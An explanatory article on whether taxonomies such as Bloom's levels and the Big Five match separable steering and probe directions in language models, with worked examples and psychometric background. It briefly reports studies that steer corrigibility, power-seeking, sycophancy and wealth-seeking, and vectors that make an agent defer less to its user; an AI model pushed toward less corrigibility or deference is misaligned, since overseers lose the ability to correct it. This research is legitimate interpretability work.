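# Do human-invented behavioural taxonomies correspond to separable directions inside language models?

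## Behavioural categories and directions in a language model

A behavioural taxonomy is a set of categories for dividing up a domain of human behaviour, such as six levels of thinking or five personality traits. Educators, psychologists and philosophers drew up the best-known ones to describe people. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since looked for each category as a direction in the numbers that a model computes while it reads and writes. They then add that direction back into the numbers to try to strengthen or weaken the behaviour. Whether this works depends partly on people and partly on models, and it is easy to confuse facts about the two.

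A developer who wants a model to answer questions about savings more cautiously might build a "risk aversion" vector by averaging the model's internal activations for words about safety and for words about risk, then subtracting the risk average from the safety average. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built the reverse vector, which points towards risk, in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. Adding it while the model chose between options such as a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 barely changed the choices. They also made two vectors by fitting each to the model's own responses to gambles. These shifted the choices towards risk when added and towards caution when subtracted.

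The word-list vector had a plausible name but little of the effect, perhaps because it tracked risk as a topic rather than willingness to take risks. The better vectors could be mislabelled too. "Risk aversion" is the right name only if the vector changes how the model weighs uncertain outcomes, rather than simply making its answers gloomier. The vector would have to work on more than money, or the label should be narrower. Risk aversion would also have to exist as a general trait, which psychologists dispute.

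### Four families of categories

Reasoning levels come mostly from Bloom's taxonomy, which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and a committee of university examiners published in 1956 so that teachers could classify what a lesson or an exam question requires. The 2001 revision has six levels, from lowest to highest: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Bloom's committee was classifying educational goals rather than students, so a "level" primarily describes a task.

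The usual list of human personality traits is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Psychologists wanted a short description of the main ways in which people differ, and arrived at this one through factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many answers by a few underlying variables. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for the five traits inside a Llama model, using the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's version of the list.

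Lists of virtues date back at least to Aristotle, who discussed courage, temperance and others as part of an account of how to live well. In 2004 the psychologists Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman sorted 24 "character strengths" under six virtues, as a counterpart to the manuals that classify mental disorders. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory to explain moral disagreement between cultures and political camps. The theory groups moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty.

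Economists infer risk dispositions from people's choices between gambles. In 2002, the psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published a widely used questionnaire that asks separately about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks, because a person can be bold in one domain and timid in another.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for a token at a given layer is its activation, written h. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

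A layer does not replace the list it receives. It reads the list, computes a correction and adds the correction on:

new h = old h + what the layer computes from old h

The running total is called the *residual stream*. Later papers credit this picture of the model to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A token's final activation is therefore its starting list of numbers plus everything the layers added, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Steering uses this property. A researcher can insert an addition at layer 20, for example, and layers 21 and up will process it along with the rest.

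Each layer also has a mechanism called attention, which lets a token use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole text, and researchers record activations there in many experiments. After the final layer, the model converts the final activation at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

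### The linear representation hypothesis

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in that space. It grew out of earlier work on single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if a single direction represented gender.

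Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people meant at least three things by the hypothesis. One is that pairs such as king and queen all differ along a common line. Another is that a simple linear formula can read the concept off an activation. The last is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. Leaving other concepts unchanged is a demanding condition, and Park and colleagues required it only for concepts that can vary independently. For example, a word can be French or English whether it is male or female, but it cannot change from English to French and from English to Russian at once. The categories in some taxonomies look more like these two language changes than like language and gender.

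How far the hypothesis holds depends on the concept and the model. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which models represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent only some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Several models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that the hypothesis never covered that feature. Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the hypothesis for one feature at a time and to specify the model, layer and set of texts. By that standard, "the Big Five are directions in language models" combines many separate claims, some of which may be true.

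Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. When they used linear formulas to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, accuracy was between 62% and 75%. It rose to 99% when they classified the stones as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. The model's activations followed this division rather than the colours a spectator would use to describe the board, so anyone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the board was not linearly represented at all.

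### Building a probe and a steering vector

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a label from activations. For a yes-or-no label, the researcher gathers texts with and without the property, records h for each, and fits a list of weights w so that the weighted sum w·h is high for one group and low for the other. For a graded label, the researcher uses ordinary regression. Frising and Balcells had a model answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional people, then fitted weights to predict each trait score from the activations. A probe learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, including correlations with other properties. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which French texts are disproportionately about men, where a probe for French may also learn to respond to maleness.

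The commonest steering vector needs no fitting. It is a difference of means:

v = mean(h with property) − mean(h without)

and the researcher applies it while the model writes:

h' = h + a·v

where a is the dose, positive to strengthen the property and negative to weaken it. Take activations of only three numbers. Two texts with the property give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two without it give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2). The averages are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so v is (2, 0, 0), and a dose of 1.5 turns an activation of (0, 5, 2) into (3, 5, 2). The third number varied within both groups in the same way, and the subtraction removed it. Anything that differs *between* the groups stays in, wanted or not. If the cautious examples happen to be longer, v will carry length along with caution.

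Doses are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the length of the vector, the usual size of activations in the model and the number of places where the researcher adds the vector. Frising and Balcells found that output turned to gibberish beyond 0.4, while Zhu and colleagues went up to 900. It is also unclear why such a crude operation works. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering shifts the odds the model assigns to a concept before it has seen any evidence in the prompt. On this account, behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as the dose increases, so a slightly larger dose can sometimes produce a sudden change. Their predictions correlated at 0.98 with a Llama model's behaviour on held-out data.

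Probe weights and steering vectors are lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers often use one as the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different kinds of object. If we rewrite a model so that the number at one position in every activation is ten times larger, and adjust the later layers so that the output stays the same, both must change to work as before. The steering vector needs an entry ten times larger at that position, and the probe needs a weight ten times smaller. So the weights that best detect a trait are not necessarily the best vector for changing it.

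### From activation addition to persona vectors

Before 2023, methods for steering models through their activations typically needed a separate round of optimisation for each vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It adds the difference between the activations on the two prompts to the model's own activations. When they added a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL, an old and small model, it mentioned weddings more than 90% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

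A topic is easy to detect because a few words show whether a text is about it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) studied more abstract concepts, including honesty, emotion, power-seeking, and probability and risk. They gave a model varied texts, prompted it to consider the amount of a given concept in each, and looked for a direction in the resulting activations. They used such directions to monitor and control a model, and raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

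*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) made the vectors less noisy by using hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, so that everything but the answer cancelled out. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, adding the vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat with a multiplier of +1 raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and a multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, a multiplier of +1 slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60.

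In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors. These are also differences of means, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure is automated and needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Chen and colleagues mainly studied faults, such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Because a description is enough to produce a vector, covering a whole taxonomy takes little more effort than covering a single trait, and research on the Big Five and other schemes soon followed.

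More recent work is less optimistic about steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, note that success varies with the concept, the dataset, the wording of the prompt and the layer. Across six models and 38 datasets, they found that steering worked best where the two groups of activations were far apart relative to the scatter within each, with a correlation of 0.76. This helps a developer predict whether a vector will change the intended answers, but not whether the vector's label is accurate. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors extracted from prompts about style lost much of their effect on summaries and emails. It also reports that both the traits and the coherence of the text weakened as the researchers combined more vectors, which is a problem for anyone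 who hopes to set five traits at once.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The question of whether human categories match directions in a model involves three claims: that the taxonomy describes people well, that the model represents the taxonomy's categories, and that a developer can control each category without changing the others.

Whether a taxonomy describes people well is a question for psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and experiments on a model cannot settle it. A taxonomy that describes people badly can still yield vectors. The internet is full of text about star signs, so a "Sagittarius" vector might well make a model write like the Sagittarius of the horoscopes, but that would not be evidence for astrology. In a real case, *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracted directions for the mental functions in Carl Jung's typology,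 the ancestor of the Myers-Briggs test, which many personality psychologists regard with suspicion.

A sound taxonomy may have no counterpart in the model. Researchers found the Big Five by applying factor analysis to differences in people's answers. A model learns from text, where conscientious characters may also tend to be agreeable, so its activations need not separate the two traits. Successfully controlling a behaviour also does not prove that the model has a matching category. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) used word counts to identify words typical of a given reading level, then raised those words' scores just before the model chose its next token, without changing its activations. A second model judged 85% of the resulting texts to be at the intended level, compared with 37% when the researchers asked for the level in the prompt.

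A vector can fail to control one category by itself, even where the taxonomy is good and the model represents it, because the vector carries everything its examples had in common. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, explain this using the instruction to reason as a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows. A vector built by contrasting this instruction with a neutral one includes both the general request to use an ethical framework and the specific request to use Kant's, and the general request would fit a utilitarian equally well. They suggest that a vector controls what its contrast varied, rather than what its name describes. The developer with the "risk aversion" vector has the same problem. If the cautious examples also contain more hedging and refusals, the vector may produce those instead and still pass a test that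 scores only caution.

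## Three meanings of "separable": readable, distinct and independently controllable

Researchers who report that a language model has separable directions for two traits may mean that a probe can read each trait from the activations, that the vectors for the two traits point in different directions, or that a developer can change one trait without changing the other. A taxonomy can pass one of these tests and fail another.

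### What each test requires

A category is *decodable* if a probe trained on some examples can read it from the model's activations on new examples. The usual score for a yes-or-no category is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random example in the category than to a random example outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The test covers one category at a time, so a probe "for courage" can reach 1 by responding to justice if the two always occur together in the examples.

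Two categories are *geometrically distinct* if their vectors point in clearly different directions. Researchers usually measure this with the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where u·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, which matters when a developer adds several vectors at once. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the lengths of trait vectors vary substantially from layer to layer, so a long vector can dominate the sum.

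A category is *selectively controllable* if steering can change it while leaving neighbouring categories nearly unchanged. Of the three tests, only this one requires measuring the neighbouring behaviours.

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose a model keeps a single number for how demanding a question is. One probe can detect whether the question is above level 2, and another whether it is above level 4, by comparing that number with different cut-offs. Both categories are perfectly decodable, but the two probes use the same weights, so their cosine similarity is 1. Directions can also overlap because of the examples used to find them. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), the activations for warmth and sycophancy did not separate cleanly, probably because some texts meant to show only one of the traits showed both. Making the vectors perpendicular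 before steering did not eliminate interference between traits.

Distinct vectors do not guarantee selective control either. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The agent, a Qwen model, could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help, and without steering it mostly asked for help. No two vectors had a cosine above 0.086, yet in 50 test scenarios, all five mainly made the agent less likely to ask. Every vector changed at least one other trait at least as much as its own. The persistence vector, for example, shifted autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and lowered persistence by 0.52.

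Most of these vectors came from different layers, so the cosines between them mean little. The tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer and had a cosine of −0.065, but both raised autonomy. Yap's measure probably exaggerates this overlap in their effects. Yap counted a run as autonomous whenever the agent asked the user no questions, even if it did nothing else, and the risk vector mostly stopped the questions without prompting any other action.

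The risk vector also shows that a category can be readable without being controllable. Its probe explained 79.5% of the variance in the labels and the tool-use probe explained 79.2%, but only the tool-use vector made the agent act more. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar case in a Gemma model. A probe could read whether a gain or loss had been cashed in or was only on paper, which affects how much risk people take, but adding the corresponding direction did not reliably change the model's choices. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the distance between the two groups of activations explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success. Bhattarai and Alhanai's more encouraging result used a measure that also accounts for the scatter within each group.

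A vector that fails one of these tests may still pass another. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness correlated at 0.60, yet adding the nervousness vector mainly changed nervousness. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that made models perform a task even though the models' own output layers could not decode the task from the activations. This is a narrower sense of "decodable", since a trained probe might have succeeded.

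A category can be both readable and controllable. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that the language of a text was linearly readable and steerable in several model families, although the best layer varied. But language is an unusually clear-cut category, and few categories in a personality questionnaire are likely to be as easy to read and steer.

### Small cosines by chance

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. If we represent them as unit vectors in d dimensions and rotate the axes so that one lies along an axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the other vector's coordinate on that axis. That vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size. This is 0.71 in two dimensions, but 1/64, or about 0.016, in a model whose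 activations hold 4,096 numbers. In such a model, roughly 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03.

Two vectors extracted from pure noise would look distinct. Activations in Yap's model hold 2,048 numbers, so the cosine similarity between two random vectors is typically about 0.022 in magnitude. The similarity between the tool-use and risk vectors was −0.065, about three times that magnitude, so those two vectors were, if anything, more closely related than random ones.

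Even 1/√d may be the wrong baseline, because activations do not spread evenly over all their dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, recorded a Llama model's activations on 200 prompts and found appreciable variation in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. Random directions within a 60-dimensional space would have a typical cosine of 0.13, though 60 is probably an underestimate, since 200 prompts can show variation in at most 199 dimensions. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the vectors each time would give a better baseline.

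Two scores can be dependent even when their directions are perpendicular. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with points spread evenly over a sphere. The east–west and north–south axes are perpendicular, but a point at the eastern extreme cannot also be at the northern one, so knowing one coordinate can narrow the range of the other.

Low cosines are still useful. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) derives a bound on the error that follows an intervention, and in its numerical example the error is smaller when features overlap less. But the derivation starts from the features that make up the model's activations, so a researcher would need to establish whether a vector labelled "conscientiousness" is one of them.

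### Two correlated traits, two answers

The extraction method can determine how distinct two traits appear. For example, a hypothetical model's activations might hold just two numbers, a = (s1, s2), where s1 is a text's level of conscientiousness and s2 its level of agreeableness. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two correlate at 0.6 in the researcher's texts.

To build a difference-of-means vector for conscientiousness, the researcher splits the texts at the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the high group averages 0.8 on s1 and the low group −0.8. Because of the correlation, s2 follows 0.6 of the way, to 0.48 and −0.48. The difference is (1.6, 0.96), which is proportional to (1, 0.6). By the same reasoning, the vector for agreeableness is proportional to (0.6, 1), and the cosine between the two is

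(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / (1² + 0.6²) = 1.2 / 1.36 ≈ 0.88

Another researcher fits a regression to predict each trait from the activation. The best weights for conscientiousness are (1, 0), because s1 alone gives the trait's value. The best weights for agreeableness are (0, 1), so the cosine between the two weight vectors is 0. This researcher reports that the traits are perfectly separate, although the first reported that they nearly coincide, using the same model, texts and traits.

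The angle between two directions also depends on how we define angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles. It instead uses the causal inner product, proposed by Park and colleagues, which corrects for the covariance of the vectors that a model uses to score its vocabulary. In the toy example, a similar correction using the covariance of the activations gives both researchers a cosine of 0.6, which is the correlation in the texts.

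| Method | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | 0.88 |
| Regression weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Either method, angles corrected for covariance | as above | as above | 0.6 |

For steering, the regression weights are better here. Adding them, (1, 0), changes only conscientiousness, while adding the difference of means, (1, 0.6), also raises agreeableness. The difference of means is better if the traits are uncorrelated and the model represents conscientiousness along (1, 0) and agreeableness along (0.6, 0.8). The difference of means for conscientiousness is then (1, 0), which changes only that trait. The regression weights are (1, −0.75), because the probe has to subtract the contribution of agreeableness to the first number. Adding those weights to the activation lowers agreeableness by 0.6 for every 1 that it raises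 conscientiousness. A researcher cannot tell from the cosines alone which of these situations applies.

The gap between the two methods is large in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a family of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that corrects for this variation, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker chose doses that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally.

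The best probes reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Yet the best probe for truthfulness steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means. Directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well, largely because the texts for probing and steering differed.

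A probe can differ from a good steering vector because it also has to cancel noise. Someone recording a singer beside a busy road could place a second microphone near the traffic and subtract its signal. This would make the song clearer, but changing the second microphone's signal would not affect the singer. Similarly, a probe can give weight to activation values that help cancel noise but don't influence the trait.

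### Vectors that detect a property and steer it backwards

A vector can even detect a behaviour very well but make that behaviour less likely when a developer adds the vector. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for such cases among attention heads, the components of each layer's attention mechanism. They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. For each head, they computed a difference-of-means vector from two groups of multiple-choice answers. They kept the heads whose vectors distinguished the groups well, with a minimum AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on the model and concept, and steered with each vector at more than 40 strengths.

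For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, the researchers selected three vectors that had the opposite of the intended effect. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the dose rose.

The total of 45 does not show how common reversed vectors are, because Torop and colleagues were searching for them. In a fuller count in Gemma, 85 of the 529 heads that detected a concept well had a consistently reversed effect of at least 0.1 on the concept score, and 95 had a normal effect of that size. Reversal was much rarer in the outputs of whole layers, where researchers more often add vectors. It occurred in 4 of 91 cases, and none of those effects reached 0.3.

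A thermometer connected to an air conditioner behaves similarly. Its reading rises with the temperature of the room, but warming the thermometer itself makes the room colder. Torop and colleagues found that pushing a reversed head towards a concept tended to make later heads' activations look as though the concept were absent. When they used this sign to decide which vectors to flip, an existing steering method improved in 27 of 30 experiments. They do not claim to have found a mechanism like the thermometer's.

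### Different vectors with similar effects

When a vector does steer in the intended direction, it may be one of many that would. For small doses, the change in a model's output scores is approximately

change in scores ≈ a·J·v

where a is again the dose, and J is a matrix that records how much each score changes with each number in the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies J·v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no test of the model's outputs can show which is the "real" direction for the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath call steering vectors *non-identifiable* for this reason. The argument is weaker than it looks, because J differs from prompt to prompt and v₀ would have to have no effect on any of them.

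Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether adding a random perpendicular vector to a trait's vector changes a model's outputs. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they built a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts and used classifiers to score the outputs on 100 new prompts. Over ten random vectors per trait, the addition changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

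This part of the evidence is not strong. The random vectors had a length of 1, which may be much shorter than the steering vector. In a separate check, adding vectors as long as the steering vector changed the output scores considerably. For truthfulness in Qwen, the addition moved the scores by 118 units, slightly more than the 113 units from steering itself. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even further, with the effect of addition between 0.47 and 0.73 times the effect of replacement. But replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length shifts the activation about 1.41 times as far as adding one does, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 from geometry alone. All five results for Qwen are close to that.

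More interestingly, they compared two extraction methods, the difference of means and the direction along which activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors for the same trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the classifier scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, vectors with a cosine of −0.54 produced scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. However, two vectors that both steer weakly would also produce similar scores, and Frising and Balcells found that directions of maximum variance did not work for steering personality.

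Other work also supports the conclusion that different directions can change the same behaviour. Yap's nearly perpendicular vectors all made the model ask the user fewer questions, and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found several separate components that could each shift risk-taking. Small cosines between categories are therefore harder to interpret. If two vectors for the *same* trait can have a cosine of 0.2, then a cosine of 0.2 between the vectors for courage and temperance is poor evidence that the model treats them as different virtues.

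### When one direction is the wrong shape

All these tests assume that each category has its own direction, which may not be true of some categories. Suppose that a model placed Bloom's six levels in order at evenly spaced points on a line, from 1 for remembering to 6 for creating. Subtracting the average of the other five levels from each gives −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3. The vectors for the three lower levels therefore point the same way, with cosines of 1, and those for the three upper levels point the opposite way. Adding a large multiple of the "applying" vector would push the model down through understanding to remembering. A linear probe for applying would also do badly, because no single cut-off separates a middle level from both ends. A researcher might conclude that the model does not represent Bloom's levels, even though it represents them in the right order.

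Several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single vector can represent "one day later". If the days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, with a cosine of −0.90. To move every day forward, a developer would have to rotate the activations rather than add the same vector to each.

Other features take several numbers to describe, as a position on a map does. If boldness with money and boldness with health had separate directions, a "risk" vector would combine them in proportions that depend on the researcher's examples. It could steer both kinds of boldness without corresponding to any single division within the model.

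Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, still assume that each concept has a direction, but no longer require the directions of independent concepts to be perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, their directions can't all be perpendicular to each other. For a given prompt, the ideal steering step leads from the current activation to one that produces fluent text with the desired concept. They describe this step, which is the axis of the cylinder, as a weighted sum of many concept directions whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel out.

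A steering vector built from many prompts will rarely match the axis for a particular prompt. Gao and colleagues describe the leftover part using a plane perpendicular to the axis. In some sectors of the plane, the leftover strengthens the desired concept, while in others competing concepts dominate and delay or suppress the desired one. A researcher who knows the axis can calculate the leftover's size but not whether it lies in a helpful sector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis.

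Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts, using Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. As they predicted, shrinking the sideways part raised both the dose at which the concept appeared and the dose at which the text became incoherent. They also predicted that prompts with similar axes would not necessarily respond to similar doses, and in Gemma the correlation was −0.034. That result would fit any theory in which success depends on something besides the axis, so it is weak support for the cylinder in particular. The experiments are better evidence that the sideways part matters than that a two-dimensional plane is enough to describe it. If the hypothesis is right, a vector for a sound category can still succeed on one prompt and fail on another.

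## How psychometrics tests whether a category measures something

A steering experiment usually takes its category from psychology or education and assumes that the category is sound. Psychologists test whether a category is sound with methods they developed for questionnaires and ability tests. They cannot observe conscientiousness or intelligence directly, so they cannot check a test score against the trait itself.

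### Construct validity

An employer can check whether a test predicts sales by hiring people who took it and counting their sales, but psychologists have nothing comparable to count for "anxiety proneness". In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term *construct validity* for such cases. Cronbach and Meehl set out what it requires in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute that psychologists assume people have and infer from their performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of that attribute.

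"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but not to show that the test measures anxiety proneness, because ambitious students might also sweat at the news. In further hypothetical results, the test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits a test of anxiety proneness rather than ambition.

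These results count as evidence only because a theory of anxiety predicts them. Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. When the network contains few laws, people can use the same word for different things. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for physical attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them that a test measures aggressiveness. A developer who builds a steering vector from a one-line description of a trait has a similar problem, because few predictions follow from naming the trait.

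Researchers can also check a test by trying to change its scores. If coaching raises a pupil's score on an intelligence test and also improves their schoolwork, the test has tracked a change in ability, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of ability. Likewise, if a vector raises a model's score on a personality questionnaire, researchers need to check whether the model's other behaviour changes too. Even after a construct passes many checks, it is, in Cronbach and Meehl's words, "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

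### Convergent and discriminant validity

Two tests can agree because they share a method. In 1920 Edward Thorndike complained that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he thought unreasonably high. The raters had apparently let a general impression of each teacher influence both ratings. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure responds to its own trait more than to neighbouring ones.

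To check both, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. Suppose people rate their own conscientiousness and agreeableness, and their friends rate them too. The numbers below are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between repeated uses of the same measure. In this version the measures pass:

| | Conscientiousness, self | Agreeableness, self | Conscientiousness, friends | Agreeableness, friends |
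|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, self | (0.85) | | | |
| Agreeableness, self | 0.30 | (0.82) | | |
| Conscientiousness, friends | 0.55 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Agreeableness, friends | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 | (0.78) |

Measurements of the same trait by the two methods correlate at 0.55 and 0.50. These correlations are higher than those between different traits measured by different methods (0.15 and 0.12). They are also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method (0.30 and 0.28), which a shared format could inflate. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske would also want the correlations between traits to follow the same pattern whichever method is used.

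Here the same measures fail:

| | Conscientiousness, self | Agreeableness, self | Conscientiousness, friends | Agreeableness, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, self | (0.85) | | | |
| Agreeableness, self | 0.70 | (0.82) | | |
| Conscientiousness, friends | 0.40 | 0.38 | (0.80) | |
| Agreeableness, friends | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.68 | (0.78) |

People's self-ratings correlate with their friends' ratings of the same trait, at 0.40 and 0.39 for the two traits. But self-ratings of conscientiousness correlate slightly more strongly, at 0.42, with friends' ratings of *agreeableness*. A researcher who looked at one trait at a time would miss this. The measures may be picking up little more than whether someone makes a good impression.

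In real data, measures of the same trait often correlate no more strongly with each other than with measures of different traits. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Three subtests of "social intelligence" from the 1930s correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, which gave no reason to regard social intelligence as a separate ability. Campbell and Fiske thought a study of trainee clinical psychologists was about as good as personality ratings got. Even there, self-ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness and at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

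*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies the same logic to software, with a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it should not be predicting. The test could reveal, for example, that a tool for diagnosing depression is really detecting anxiety.

### Factor analysis and model fit

A questionnaire with 100 items has 4,950 correlations, too many to inspect, so psychologists turn to factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five. With a single underlying variable, or factor, the model for each item is

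answer = loading × factor + error

where the answer and the factor are in standard deviations from the average, the loading is the strength of the item's dependence on the factor, and the errors on different items are independent. The correlation between two items is then the product of their loadings. If items about tidiness, paying bills and finishing tasks have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their correlations should be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Among people with exactly the same level of the factor, the answers should not correlate at all.

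Model fit is how closely such predictions match the data. Three items are too few to test fit, because three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations exactly. If a fourth item, about punctuality, has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If its correlation with finishing tasks is 0.60 instead of 0.30, those two items share something the factor doesn't account for, and the researcher may need a second factor.

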